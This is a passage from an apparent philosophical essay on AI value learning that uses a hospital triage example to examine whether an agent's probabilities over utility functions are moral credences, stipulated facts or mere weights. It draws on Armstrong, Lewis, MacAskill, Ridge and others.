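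Suppose that after hearing the ethicist, the agent gives a probability of 0.4 to there being no moral facts. It divides the other 0.6 between its two functions in the same proportions as before, so the sickest-first function gets 0.49 and the youngest-first function gets 0.11. If we count "nothing is correct" as zero utility whatever the agent does, each action's expected utility is:

0.6 × its old expected utility + 0.4 × 0

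Treating the sickest is now worth 0.49 instead of 0.82, and treating the youngest is worth 0.11 instead of 0.18. Both values fell by 40%, so the agent still treats the sickest. The ranking would stay the same even if the probability that nothing is correct were 0.99, as long as the agent's choice doesn't affect that probability. Armstrong's requirement does no harm here, because dividing the two weights by 0.6 gives the weights he would have used.

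The possibility that nothing is correct can change the agent's choice if some penalties apply regardless of the moral facts. Suppose that reaching the sickest patient requires a helicopter, and that the designer subtracts 0.5 from the agent's total whenever it uses one. If the agent rules out the possibility that nothing is correct, treating the sickest is worth 0.82 − 0.5 = 0.32, and treating the youngest is worth 0.18. If the agent gives that possibility a probability of 0.4, treating the sickest is worth about −0.01 and treating the youngest about 0.11. The agent switches to treating the youngest once that probability exceeds about 0.22.

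A fallback goal can have a similar effect. Suppose the designer tells the agent to follow the hospital's wishes if there are no moral facts, and the hospital wants to treat the youngest. The agent's 0.4 credence that there are no moral facts now counts in favor of treating the youngest, which is worth 0.11 + 0.4 = 0.51, compared with 0.49 for treating the sickest. The agent would therefore treat the youngest, even though it thinks there probably are moral facts and that they probably favor the sickest.

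Bostrom's moral-rightness proposal has a different kind of fallback. If the AI assigns a high enough probability to there being no suitable moral truths, it follows humanity's idealized wishes instead, or shuts down. A cutoff of 0.5 would make the agent in the hospital ignore a 0.4 probability that nothing is correct, but abandon morality at 0.51. Weighting the fallback by that probability avoids the jump, but the agent then has to trade off morality against the fallback even when it thinks there are moral facts.

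If there is no fallback, the agent acts as if some utility function is correct, however unlikely it thinks that is. This is a version of the wager on realism. If nothing matters, we lose nothing by acting as if something does, and if something does matter, we may gain a lot. Jacob Ross defended a similar argument in *Rejecting Ethical Deflationism* (2006), concluding that when we decide what to do, we may set aside theories on which all our options are equally good.

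*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill, 2014) gives an example that shows the appeal of this reasoning. Jane is choosing between foie gras and a vegetarian risotto that she would enjoy just as much. She thinks animal welfare probably has no moral value, in which case the dishes are equally good. But she gives some credence to the view that it has value, and on that view the risotto is better. It seems clear that she should order the risotto, because it is better on one of the views she takes seriously and no worse on the other.

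The comparison with Jane may not carry over to nihilism, the view that nothing is good or bad. The first view in Jane's case ranks the dishes as equal, whereas a nihilist denies that there is any ranking. MacAskill raised this kind of objection in *The Infectiousness of Nihilism* (2013). If the value of an action given nihilism is undefined instead of zero, then multiplying it by 0.4 and adding the result to 0.49 gives an undefined total. Any credence in nihilism above zero would then stop the agent from ranking its options.

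A designer can avoid the breakdown by entering a zero, but nihilism gives no reason to choose that number. MacAskill and colleagues leave error theory out of their account of moral uncertainty and assume it is false, since otherwise their book would have no subject matter.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Against the Normative Realist's Wager* (2022), argues against the claim that we have nothing to lose if moral realism is false. He describes a deal that pays you a modest sum if realism is true but burns many people alive if it is false. Someone who ignores the second possibility should take the deal, which is horrifying. Most of us would still care about those people if we learned that there were no moral facts, so we have what the formula would call a fallback goal. A value learner need not have one, so assigning zero value to every outcome if realism is false, which is wrong for us, might be accurate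 for it. This is a strong reason for designers to give it a fallback goal.

Using the same zero would be a mistake when the true utility function is merely missing from the pool. The missing function ranks the agent's options, possibly in the opposite order to those in the pool, so a 0.4 probability that something is missing should give the agent a reason to find out what it is. Vallinder considers adding a "none of the above" proposition to an agent's possibilities, and reports the objection that the agent would have to assign a probability to something it doesn't understand. The alternative is to let the agent discover new candidates over time.

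Suppose the agent considers a third idea, that the patients should draw lots, and gives it a probability of 0.25. A principle called reverse Bayesianism requires the old candidates to keep their ratio, so their probabilities fall from 0.82 and 0.18 to about 0.61 and 0.14. Vallinder doubts that this is always right. If you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, you may conclude that they are having an affair. When someone points out that they could be planning your surprise party, you should lose much more confidence in the affair than in the possibility that your partner is overworked. In the hospital, discovering the lottery might similarly count more against one of the old functions than the other, and the basic formula doesn't determine which.

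### Belief, desire and Lewis's theorem

On the moral-fact reading, the hospital agent's 0.82 has to function as a credence, which is a kind of belief, even though the agent also uses it to determine how much it wants to treat the sickest patient. Many philosophers, following David Hume, think that beliefs and desires are separate and that neither can play the other's role.

Human moral judgments resemble beliefs in some ways. Vallinder describes an argument by the philosopher Michael Smith that moral judgments differ in importance, confidence and stability. Someone might be surer that murder is wrong than that abortion is, while thinking that if both are wrong, they are equally wrong. If a moral judgment were just a feeling of disapproval, its strength could represent only one of these features. In a value learner, a utility function's scores represent importance, its posterior probability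 represents confidence, and the likelihoods determine how easily new evidence would change that probability.

*Empirical evidence for moral Bayesianism* (2024) tested whether people's moral judgments follow the rule that the probability that one of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of their separate probabilities. In this respect, degrees of moral judgment were more like degrees of belief than degrees of desire. The result concerns how people hold moral opinions, and an error theorist could accept it, since people can have orderly beliefs about things that don't exist.

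David Lewis's *Desire as Belief* (1988) and *Desire as Belief II* (1996) raise a mathematical problem for the view that a rational agent desires something exactly as strongly as it believes that thing would be good. Let A be the proposition that the sickest patient gets the dose, and let G be the proposition that it would be good if A were true. If V(A) is the strength of the agent's desire for A and P(G) is its credence in G, the view requires that V(A) = P(G) and that this remain true as the agent learns.

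1. The value of A is the average value of the worlds in which A is true, weighted by how probable each would be if A were true.

2. Learning that A is true therefore doesn't change V(A), because the calculation already supposed that A was true. This assumes that the value of each fully described world stays fixed.

3. Learning A does change the credence in G, from P(G) to P(G | A). Since desire has to match belief both before and after, and V(A) hasn't changed, P(G) must equal P(G | A). In other words, A and G must be independent.

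4. They can't remain independent whatever the agent learns. Suppose P(A) is 0.5, P(G) is 0.8 and the two are independent. The probability that both are false is 0.1. If the agent learns only that at least one of them is true, it rules this out, and P(G) rises to 0.8 / 0.9, or about 0.89. But P(G | A) is still 0.8, because the agent has ruled out only cases in which A was false.

Belief and desire no longer match, since the third step required 0.89 to equal 0.8. The only agents that avoid this mismatch are those whose credences are already so extreme that they have nothing relevant left to learn.

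Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit reply in *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004) that the argument assumes G is the same proposition throughout. If what is good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, then "it would be good if A were true" may express one proposition before the agent learns something and another afterwards, so the contradiction need not arise. Some metaethical views have this consequence. But this reply is unavailable on the moral-fact reading if moral truth is taken to be independent of what anyone thinks.

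Richard Bradley and Christian List, in *Desire-as-Belief Revisited* (2009), question the assumption that the value of a fully described world stays fixed when an agent's beliefs change. If the description covers only nonmoral facts, an agent that wants what it believes to be good should value the same world differently after changing its mind about what is good. Learning about values can then change the agent's desires without making them inconsistent.

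Lewis's theorem doesn't apply to the value learner because the value learner never sets V(A) equal to P(G). In Armstrong's formula, the value of a world stays fixed, because observations change only how probable the agent thinks each world is. That can't be why the theorem doesn't apply, because the second step of its proof assumes fixed values too.

In the hospital example, G is the claim that the sickest-first function is correct. That function assigns 1 to every world in which A is true, and the youngest-first function assigns 0 to all of them, so by the formula, the value of A is P(G | A). After the agent learns that at least one of A and G is true, it values A at 0.8 but believes G to degree 0.89. This is consistent, but the agent doesn't want A exactly as much as it believes A to be good. The difference didn't appear in most of the earlier examples because the agent's decision to treat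 someone wasn't evidence about morality.

Lewis also considered this conditional version and did not think it turned beliefs into desires. The agent has a single, unchanging desire for the world to be good, and it uses its beliefs to judge which actions are likely to satisfy that desire. Hume could have accepted this, and it fits Bostrom's remark that a value learner changes its beliefs about its goal while the goal remains the same.

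Petersen reaches the same conclusion by considering what learning requires. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, learned to value its queen but will sacrifice the queen to win. Valuing the queen includes an implicit claim about what leads to winning, which experience can correct. A final goal includes no such claim, so evidence can't correct it. If the agent in the hospital has the final goal of doing what is right, the ethicist can only help it find out what that goal requires, not give it a better one.

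Petersen thinks this is enough to count as learning values, provided the goal starts out vague. In *A Christmas Carol*, Ebenezer Scrooge seems to give up the goal of hoarding wealth for that of spreading good cheer. But we could also say that he wanted to be happy all along and discovered what happiness consists of. Similarly, an agent with the goal of doing what is right would be filling in the details of something it has always wanted.

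The agent still needs a way to decide which details to fill in. Petersen proposes overall coherence, where the agent can revise any of its beliefs or goals to reduce the conflict between them. He suggests that coherence might then be the agent's real and unchanging final goal. A moral realist should resist this, because a coherent set of moral views can be false. Vallinder notes a similar worry about reflective equilibrium, the common method in ethics of adjusting principles and judgments until they fit. If the method never moves people far from where they started, two people with different starting points may both reach coherence and still disagree. For the realist, coherence can at most be evidence of moral truth, and the agent would need to know how good that evidence is.

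### Whether moral credence should guide action

Even if the agent has well-founded credences in moral facts, it's not obvious that it should act on them. Hedden doubts that people should act on theirs. He distinguishes what we objectively ought to do, which depends on how things really are, from what we subjectively ought to do, which also depends on our beliefs about descriptive facts. If you reasonably mistake rat poison pills for painkillers, you subjectively ought to give them to a friend with a headache, but objectively you ought not to. The "super-subjective" ought would also depend on our moral uncertainty.

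On the leading account of that third ought, we should calculate an action's expected value under each moral theory, multiply it by our credence in the theory, and add the results. This is the value learner's rule in slightly different notation. Hedden thinks it is the best candidate for a formal theory of acting under moral uncertainty, because it takes into account both how likely each theory is and how much is at stake if it is true. But he thinks it fails, partly because it requires us to compare the scales on which different theories measure value. More basically, he tentatively doubts that any important sense of "ought" depends on our uncertainty about fundamental moral facts.

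In a variant of the hospital example, one agent gives a patient the wrong drug because of a misleading blood test, and another lets him die because it is 99% confident that patients of his race don't matter. Both follow their credences. It is natural to say that the first agent did what it ought to have done, given what it knew, but much less natural to say this of the second, even if it calculated perfectly and its designer had supplied the likelihoods in good faith.

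MacAskill's main reply is that people need guidance they can use. He describes a doctor, Susan, who can give a drug to one human patient, to two chimpanzees, or to all three in smaller doses. She thinks it equally likely that the chimpanzees' welfare doesn't matter and that it matters as much as a human's. Splitting the drug almost completely cures the human and half cures the chimpanzees. On either view, this is within one point of the best option, where completely curing a patient who matters is worth 100 points. Giving the whole drug to the human or to the chimpanzees risks a serious wrong, so splitting it seems to be the responsible choice, although Susan knows that it isn't the best option on either view.

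"Do what is actually right" doesn't help Susan, because she doesn't know what is right. It also doesn't help the designer of a value learner, who has to give the machine some rule for acting before anyone has settled ethics. The designer could have the agent follow whichever theory it finds most probable, but Hedden himself points out that such an agent would go ahead with an act if it were 51% confident that the act was slightly better than the alternative and 49% confident that it was monstrous.

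The reply gives us a reason to weigh actions by moral credence when the credences are reasonable, as Susan's seem to be, but it doesn't remove the problem of the agent that ignores patients of one race. Whether the credences are reasonable depends on the likelihoods. Treating the sickest is a sensible response to moral uncertainty if the designer had good grounds for the 0.9 and the 0.2. If the designer made them up, the agent is acting on the designer's guesses about morality, even if it calculates the posterior correctly.

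## The posterior as a relation the designer stipulates

Designers who think there are no moral facts can still build the hospital agent, and it will still arrive at 0.82. They can adopt the stipulated-fact reading, on which the number is an ordinary credence, or the weighting reading, on which it only measures influence.

These two differ in the role the ethicist's statement plays. They are easy to confuse because neither involves moral truth and both can use the same arithmetic.

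### Evidence or definition

Suppose the ethicist says "the sickest" on Monday and "the youngest" on Tuesday, although nothing about the patients has changed.

If "correct" means the function she would endorse after a month of reflection, each answer is evidence about a verdict she hasn't reached yet. With the same likelihoods as before and the two answers treated as independent, the agent's credence in the sickest-first function rises to 0.82 on Monday and falls to 0.36 on Tuesday. If "correct" means the function she names when first asked, Monday's answer makes the sickest-first function correct rather than being evidence of something further, so the agent becomes certain and can ignore what she says on Tuesday. If only her latest answer counts, the agent's credence is 1 on Monday and 0 on Tuesday.

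On the weighting reading, the designer could use any of these numbers, or could simply give each function the share of her answers that favored it:

| What the designer chose | Sickest-first after Monday | Sickest-first after Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Fact: her verdict after a month of reflection | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| Fact: her first answer | 1 | 1 |
| Fact: her latest answer | 1 | 0 |
| No fact: the share of her answers | 1 | 0.5 |

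Only the 0.36 expresses doubt, although the 0.5 looks as if it does too. The agent in the last row knows exactly what she said on both days and has nothing else to find out.

These choices also determine what counts as a mistake. Suppose she had mixed up two patients' charts on Monday. If the designer defined correctness by her considered verdict, the agent should disregard Monday's answer once it learns of the mix-up. If the designer defined it by her first answer, the agent should still count Monday's answer. An agent with weights will follow whatever its rule prescribes for mixed-up charts, if it prescribes anything.

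A designer who picks the considered verdict can also measure the likelihoods. He could ask many ethicists for an immediate answer, ask them again a month later, and count how many of those who ended at "the sickest" had started there. If 90 out of 100 did, that would support the 0.9 with a kind of evidence that isn't available on the moral-fact reading. He can also check the agent's credences, which he couldn't do if they were weights. Of the functions to which the agent assigns 0.82 across many cases, about 82% should turn out to be correct.

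But reflection may not lead to a single verdict. One commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post about inferring a complete utility function from human behavior, finds it trivially true that he would have different values if he had read certain authors in a different order. Suppose the ethicist would settle on "the sickest" in 70% of the orders in which she might hear the arguments. A full account of the world would include the 70%, but not a yes or no about what she would endorse. A designer who enters 0.7 as the probability that this answer is correct has switched from a credence to a weight, perhaps without noticing.

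This lets the anti-realist explain the uncertainty that Armstrong's formula allows even in a fully described world. The designer hasn't finished defining "correct", and the probabilities set how much weight each remaining definition gets in the decision.

### The teapot and the football match

Armstrong thinks much of the research on value learning presents definitions as if they were discoveries. His post *Learning values, or defining them?* starts by asking whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars, and who won the 1986 World Cup match between England and Argentina. The referee allowed a goal that Maradona had scored with his hand, and Argentina went through to the semi-finals.

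We may never be certain of either answer, since a teapot could fall into the sun before anyone found it. But we think the teapot is either there or not, and we could have sent a probe to look in any particular spot. The match is different because we already know everything relevant, namely that Argentina won according to the officials and that one of its goals was illegal. Whether that was a proper victory depends on which part of the definition of victory we choose to emphasize.

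Researchers often say that people have a true reward function R, and that a procedure P will find it. Armstrong argues that in most cases they have instead proposed P as a definition of human values. To justify talk of a true R, they would have to show that R exists independently of P.

This distinction affects what researchers do when P goes wrong. Suppose the hospital agent asks relatives whom to treat, and their answers depend on the order of the questions. A designer who believes in a true R will probably treat this as noise and look for a better survey. A designer who sees P as a definition is more likely to ask whether the relatives' answers should decide who gets medicine at all. Armstrong reports that he found some of the problems with value-learning algorithms because he treated R as nonexistent. That is one person's experience, but his other argument doesn't rely on it. Even if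 there is a true R, nobody has defined it satisfactorily, and it is hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined.

The contrast between learning and defining isn't quite as sharp as his title suggests. Once we agree that the officials decide the winner, the football question is as factual as the teapot question. Someone who missed the tournament could be 70% confident that Argentina won, then look it up. The official result would be the true answer, and a friend's memory would be an imperfect way of estimating it. Even the teapot question needs a little defining first. One commenter pointed out that if there is a teapot on the International Space Station, the answer depends on whether the station is on the night side of Earth.

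On the stipulated-fact reading, a value learner is like the person who missed the tournament and can still learn the result. It is learning, and Armstrong's warning applies to the designer's earlier choice of what it would learn about. On the weighting reading, it is more like a fan who has watched the goal a hundred times and calls the victory 60% proper without waiting for more information.

### Biases and preferences

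Armstrong has to explain how a bias differs from a preference if people have no real values. We often say that people fail to get what they want because of a bias, which seems to assume that there is something they really want.

*Defining Human Values for Value Learners* (Sotala, 2016) describes a test in which children can point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, knowing that they will get the *other* tray's treats. Three-year-olds often point to the five and get two. It is much more natural to say that they want five treats and can't stop themselves from pointing at them than that they prefer fewer treats, which is what an economist who inferred preferences from choices would conclude. Someone who thinks values are real can add that if values are not facts about people, it is hard to see where else they could be. Scientists who spent generations studying a friendly alien species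 would presumably work out what it valued, and a sufficiently capable machine could do the same for us.

Some cases do look like this. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025), which takes values to be psychological facts, gives the example of Ben picking a can of anchovies off a shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the can. If we already know he hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation.

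The right answer is less clear in de Font-Reaulx's other example, in which a man values smoking only because he falsely believes that it barely affects his health. Should an AI help him smoke, or give him what he would want if his beliefs were accurate? Even if the AI knew everything about his psychology, including both what he wants now and what he would want if he knew the risks, more observation wouldn't settle which of the two it should act on. De Font-Reaulx leaves the question open.

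Neuroscience may not settle the matter either. Sotala proposes that human values are concepts that the brain has come to associate with good or bad feelings because of past rewards. He notes that wanting and liking have distinct neural processes, so a person can want something without liking it. He concentrates on liking, because wanting without liking resembles an unwelcome compulsion. The choice is sensible, and he calls it a preliminary conjecture, but it rests on his intuition about which values are truly important. Evidence that the two processes are distinct doesn't establish which one a machine should serve.

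An anti-realist can therefore keep the distinction between a bias and a preference, but must define it relative to a standard. The children were biased relative to what they would say they wanted, and the smoker relative to what he would want if he were better informed. When people's preferences conflict, change over time or depend on how they reflect, what counts as a bias can depend on the standard used. A realist will say that one standard is right and the others approximate it.

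In the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant tries to say what makes a utility function the right one. He suggests ranking every possible sequence of actions, taking the best, and defining the true utility function as one for which that sequence is optimal. Another participant replies that "best" is as obscure as "true", and expects that we will always worry about making mistakes by a standard we can't properly describe. The first agrees that he was speaking normatively but maintains that, in principle, there is a best way to make such judgments. His position is again the moral-fact reading, or something very close to it.

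### What behavior leaves open

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that we can't determine what someone wants from behavior alone, even if we could predict all of it perfectly. They divide a person into a reward function, which scores outcomes much as a utility function does, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behavior. The planner contains all the person's rationality and biases. A planner-reward pair is compatible with her behavior if the planner, given that reward function, would produce exactly that behavior.

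For any behavior and any reward function, there is a compatible planner, because a planner can produce that behavior whatever the reward function is.

We can see the consequences with a nurse who has treated the sicker of two patients 1,000 times in a row, in cases where the sicker patient was always the older one. Suppose the agent considers two reward functions, sickest-first and youngest-first, with a prior of 0.5 each. It also considers two planners. One picks the option with the highest reward, the other the option with the lowest, and the agent gives the first a prior of q, independently of what the nurse wants. Two combinations are compatible with what she did:

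- She wants the sickest treated and picks the highest reward, with a prior of 0.5 × q.
- She wants the youngest treated and picks the lowest reward, with a prior of 0.5 × (1 − q).

Each combination predicts every choice she made, so the agent's posterior for sickest-first is q. If the designer set q to 0.95, the agent ends up 95% confident that she wants the sickest treated. If he set it to 0.5, the agent ends up at 50%, where it started. Her first choice moves the posterior to q, and the other 999 don't change it. Asking her won't help by itself, because her answers are more behavior, and a person whose planner picks the worst option might also lie.

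The usual remedy for having too many hypotheses is Occam's razor, which favors simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a pair, and find that this doesn't help:

1. Any compatible pair contains enough information to calculate the person's behavior, so no pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself.

2. We can build some absurd pairs directly from the behavior with very little extra code. One has a planner that always behaves this way and a reward function that is zero everywhere. These pairs are therefore close to the simplest possible.

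3. Given a sensible pair, we can reverse both parts, so that the person wants the opposite and plans to get the opposite of what she wants. This adds almost nothing to the length of the program.

4. A sensible pair has to specify her biases in detail. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, and seem to do so more for chocolate than for wine. The pair must say by how much.

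A preference for simplicity thus can't distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, and it probably favors absurd pairs over sensible ones. The second claim is only probable because it depends on the fourth step, which Armstrong and Mindermann call a conjecture and support with informal arguments. The result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer is the shortest program.

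An agent that can't rule out any reward function could do a lot of damage. An earlier theorem can be used to show that, whatever such an agent does, it loses at least half as much value as it possibly could according to at least one reward function.

They conclude that an agent needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or how rational they are, which it can't derive from observation alone. They compare this to David Hume's claim that we can't infer what ought to be from what is without an extra premise. In the example, the extra premise is q, which lets the agent learn about what the nurse values from which patients she treated.

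The theorem doesn't settle whether the nurse has real values, and her behavior would be the same either way. If she does, q is a hypothesis about her psychology, and it could be false even though we could never tell from her behavior. If she doesn't, q helps determine what we mean by "her values". Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about what others want and when they are being irrational, and infer that we must share some assumptions that we didn't learn from observation. But people could share an assumption either because it is true or because they use the same definition.

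Later proposals have mostly tried to choose better assumptions. One commenter on *What is ambitious value learning?* suggests that an AI begin by learning how people want their lives to go while they work out the rest of their values. Another points out that this assumes people aren't mistaken about how they want their lives to go, and the first commenter replies that he is almost certainly mistaken about his own.

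De Font-Reaulx extends such assumptions by inferring some values from others. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten other things the cousin surely cares about. In another example, Miriam gets a flu vaccine. Suppose flu is worth −10 to her and staying well is worth 0, and she thinks the vaccine reduces her chance of flu from 0.4 to 0.1. Being vaccinated is then worth (−10 × 0.1) − (−10 × 0.4) = 3. An AI that sees her get the vaccine can infer that she dislikes flu, and from that infer how she would feel about an epidemic that has never happened.

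This is an advantage over treating every preference as separate, but the theorem still applies. If flu were worth +10 to Miriam, being vaccinated would be worth −3, and a planner that picked the worst option would still get the vaccine. De Font-Reaulx rules this out by assuming that people take effective steps towards what they want. He also cites neuroscience research that explains motivation as the brain's calculation of expected value. This evidence goes beyond behavior and makes the backwards planner look very unlikely. A designer who relies on it still has to decide that the AI should maximize the quantity the brain calculates, even for the smoker.

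### Moral credence without moral facts

The people the agent learns from have moral doubts of their own. When the ethicist says she is fairly sure that the sickest should come first, a realist can take this literally, and so can a non-objectivist, who thinks moral facts depend on our attitudes. An error theorist can say she is far too confident. Noncognitivists have more trouble, because they think her judgment is more like a desire than a belief, and it isn't obvious what it means to be fairly sure of a desire.

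Smith (2009), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, which first appeared in 2002, turned this into a standard objection. A desire's stability can account for the robustness of a moral judgment, but its strength can't account for both the judgment's importance and our confidence in it, which Smith calls certitude.

Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, reports that Smith considers adding a second layer of desire, so that to value something is to desire to desire it. One layer could then represent certitude and the other importance. Smith replies that the choice of which layer represents which would be arbitrary. It would also give the wrong results, because a strong second-order desire would always defeat a weak one, whereas great confidence in something minor only sometimes outweighs faint confidence in something major.

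Lenman's own answer is to consult an improved version of oneself, perhaps cleverer and fully informed. My certitude that I should keep a promise is my confidence that this improved self would want me to keep it, and the promise's importance is how strongly that self would want it. This confidence is ordinary credence about a descriptive matter, so Lenman in effect applies the stipulated-fact reading to humans. The view remains noncognitivist because calling the other self "improved" expresses a desire to be guided by that self. Ridge (2018), in *Normative certitude for expressivists*, objects that people can have moral doubts without thinking about whether their judgments would survive improvement. That may be a serious problem for a theory of human psychology, but a designer can choose what the agent represents.

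Sepielli (2012), in *Normative uncertainty for non-cognitivists*, looks for the missing structure in the attitude itself. He borrows Mark Schroeder's suggestion that to think murder is wrong is to be *for* blaming people for murder. Certitude is then how strongly someone is for blaming, and importance is how much blame they are for. For example, a person who is almost certain that tax evasion is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming tax evaders a little.

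Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, think Sepielli's account gets the psychology wrong. Being for something is supposed to motivate us, so a person who becomes depressed will probably be less for praising charity work. On that account, she has become less certain that charity work is right, but depression doesn't make her less certain that 2 + 2 = 4. Being for something can also respond to irrelevant reasons. If a demon threatened to torture someone's family unless they were for praising something, they might come to be for praising it without becoming more confident that it was right.

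Their other main objection is that certainty has a natural maximum, but we can always imagine wanting something more. Sepielli sets a maximum for wanting by analogy with probability. Everyone should be completely certain that an act is either wrong or not wrong, so everyone should be for *blaming or not blaming* it to degree 1. It follows that someone who is strongly but not completely for blaming an act must be even more strongly for blaming or not blaming it. It is hard to see how anyone could be motivated to do something that will happen whatever they do.

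A designer who adopts the weighting reading can avoid most of these problems. The agent's weights don't fall when it is listless, and dividing them by their total gives them a maximum of 1. The agent only has to multiply 0.6 by 0.82, so it doesn't matter whether degrees of belief and degrees of being for are similar enough to compare, which Bykvist and Olson doubt. This shows that an agent can use the formula without moral confidence, not that the 0.82 is a degree of confidence.

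Ridge, who used to defend a view like Sepielli's, now thinks noncognitivists should stop looking for extra structure in desire. Philosophers commonly identify a person's credence in a claim by the odds at which she would bet on it, for stakes she cares about. On one version, she has a credence if the best interpretation of her as a maximizer of expected utility gives her one. Ridge argues that noncognitivists can give the same account of moral credence as realists.

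The hospital agent passes this test too easily, because its choices are the same whether 0.82 is a belief or a measure of how much it cares about treating the sickest. Ridge mentions a related worry from the philosopher James Dreier, that neither realists nor noncognitivists can explain what it would be to win a bet on a fundamental moral claim. Ridge thinks both can do better than Dreier suggests. If 0.82 is a belief about the stipulated fact, winning needs no explanation, since the bettors can wait a month and ask the ethicist for her verdict, but nobody could ever win the bet if 0.82 is a weighting.

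Some noncognitivists compare moral uncertainty to being torn. *Attitudinal Ambivalence* discusses Spinoza's description of a mind that loves and hates the same thing at once. Ridge discusses a similar account that likens moral uncertainty to our hesitation over whether a man with thinning hair is bald. He objects that people agonize over moral questions as they don't over baldness. We hesitate to call the man bald even after counting his hairs, so further investigation wouldn't help. Ridge seems right about people, but the comparison suits an agent on the weighting reading well.

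It also raises the question of whether such an agent could sensibly think its values might be mistaken. Beddor's *Fallibility for Expressivists* analyzes "lying is wrong, but I might be mistaken" as an expression of moral uncertainty. If the analysis is right, a noncognitivist can say this sincerely without supposing there is an independent moral fact to be mistaken about. The analysis still needs an account of moral uncertainty in noncognitivist terms, and a weight alone doesn't provide one.

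### Whether the weights must be probabilities

Credences ought to obey the rules of probability. Vallinder examines the three standard arguments for this and concludes that they largely extend to moral claims, provided that moral judgments are beliefs. He doesn't investigate whether the arguments have sound noncognitivist versions.

Suppose exactly one of the two functions is correct, but the agent assigns 0.82 to sickest-first and 0.38 to youngest-first, for a total of 1.2. In the Dutch book argument, the agent should then be willing to pay 0.82 for a ticket that pays 1 if sickest-first is correct and 0.38 for a ticket that pays 1 if youngest-first is. It spends 1.2, gets back 1, and loses 0.2 whichever function is correct. On the stipulated-fact reading, somebody can find out which ticket pays, so this loss is a good reason for the agent to change its credences. If there is no fact about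 which function is correct, neither ticket ever pays, and the agent has no reason to buy them.

The accuracy argument measures how far credences are from the truth, for example by squaring each error and adding the results. If sickest-first is correct, the agent's credences of 0.82 in sickest-first and 0.38 in youngest-first have a penalty of 0.18² + 0.38², or about 0.177. Credences of 0.72 and 0.28 would have a penalty of about 0.157. Their penalty would also be lower if youngest-first were correct, at about 1.037 instead of 1.057. The agent could therefore become more accurate without knowing which function is correct. The argument doesn't apply to weights, because they are neither accurate nor inaccurate and so have no penalty to reduce.

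Representation theorems start from preferences instead of truth. If an agent's preferences satisfy certain conditions, it acts as if it were maximizing expected utility with some set of probabilities. This approach looks more promising for the weighting reading. But Vallinder finds it the least convincing of the three for moral claims, because it implies that we can always compare how much is at stake according to different moral theories. The theorems also show only that we can describe the agent with probabilities, not that its weights are right.

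On the weighting reading, the requirement that the weights add up to 1 needs a practical justification. If they added up to 1.2 in every world, the agent would make the same choices. If they added up to 1 in some worlds and 2 in others, the agent would count what happens in the second kind of world twice as heavily. A designer could reasonably adopt Armstrong's requirement to prevent this, but that would be a decision about how the agent should behave.

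### Shares of a population

*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil 2026) uses an AI's "credence" in a moral theory to represent the proportion of people who support it, rather than a degree of belief. If 60% of a population are utilitarians, who judge actions by their effects on well-being, utilitarianism gets 0.6. That proportion is a descriptive fact, but this doesn't give the 0.6 a stipulated-fact reading, because the AI may know exactly how many utilitarians there are and so have no uncertainty for the 0.6 to measure. The designer uses the survey to decide how much weight to give each theory.

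Their main example is a firefighting robot in a burning hospital, in a country under military blockade. It can save an unconscious patient in the right-hand room or a supply of insulin in the left-hand one. Utilitarianism favors the insulin, which may save many lives if the blockade lasts. A rule about rescuing people in immediate danger favors the patient. The robot is bad at predicting blockades, so Szabo and Modgil think it should rely less on utilitarianism when evaluating the left-hand room. For that room, one of their methods multiplies utilitarianism's weight of 0.6 by 0.1, leaves the rule's 0.4 unchanged, and rescales the results to 0.13 and 0.87. For the right-hand room, utilitarianism's weight stays at 0.6.

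The robot now has a different credence in the same theory for each room. Szabo and Modgil prove that such adjustments can make it choose an action that is worse under every theory. In their example, the left-hand room is worth 1 and the right-hand room 0 under one theory, and 4 and 3 under another, so the left is better by one point under both. But the left scores 2.2 with its weights of 0.6 and 0.4, and the right scores 2.61 with its weights of 0.13 and 0.87, so the robot chooses the right. If it used the same weights for both rooms, the left would always score exactly one point higher. Armstrong's formula permits the same reversal, because the probability that a function is correct can differ between the worlds that different actions lead to.

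Szabo and Modgil compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses when we combine the groups, and argue that it isn't necessarily a flaw. The result would be very odd if the numbers were credences about which theory is correct, since a robot's poor grasp of military affairs is no evidence against utilitarianism. The natural response would be to lower the robot's confidence that the blockade will last. The insulin would then score lower by utilitarian standards, utilitarianism would keep its 0.6, and the robot would still go left whenever both theories favored going left. A small robot in a fire may not be able to work out how unreliable its own forecasts are, so a cruder penalty could be useful in practice. But the 0.13 would then measure how far the designers want the robot to trust one way of evaluating that room.

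## How scale, blending and new information affect choice

A commenter's objection to the rule that Dewey presented in *Value loading*, that it amounts to a single complicated utility function, takes two lines to prove. Give the inner sum its own name:

V(w) = the sum over u of u(w) × P(C(u) | w)

The rule then becomes:

Choose the action a that maximizes: the sum over w of P(w | e, a) × V(w)

V depends only on the world, so the designer could calculate it before switching the agent on. The designer could then delete the pool of utility functions and their probabilities of being correct, and the agent would behave exactly the same.

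For the hospital agent that consults the ethicist, V looks like this:

| | Sickest gets the dose | Youngest gets the dose |
|---|---|---|
| She says "the sickest" | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| She says "the youngest" | 0.11 | 0.89 |

An agent that acts on this table prefers different outcomes in worlds where she gives different answers, much as someone might prefer soup in winter and salad in summer. The agent learns which row it is in when she answers.

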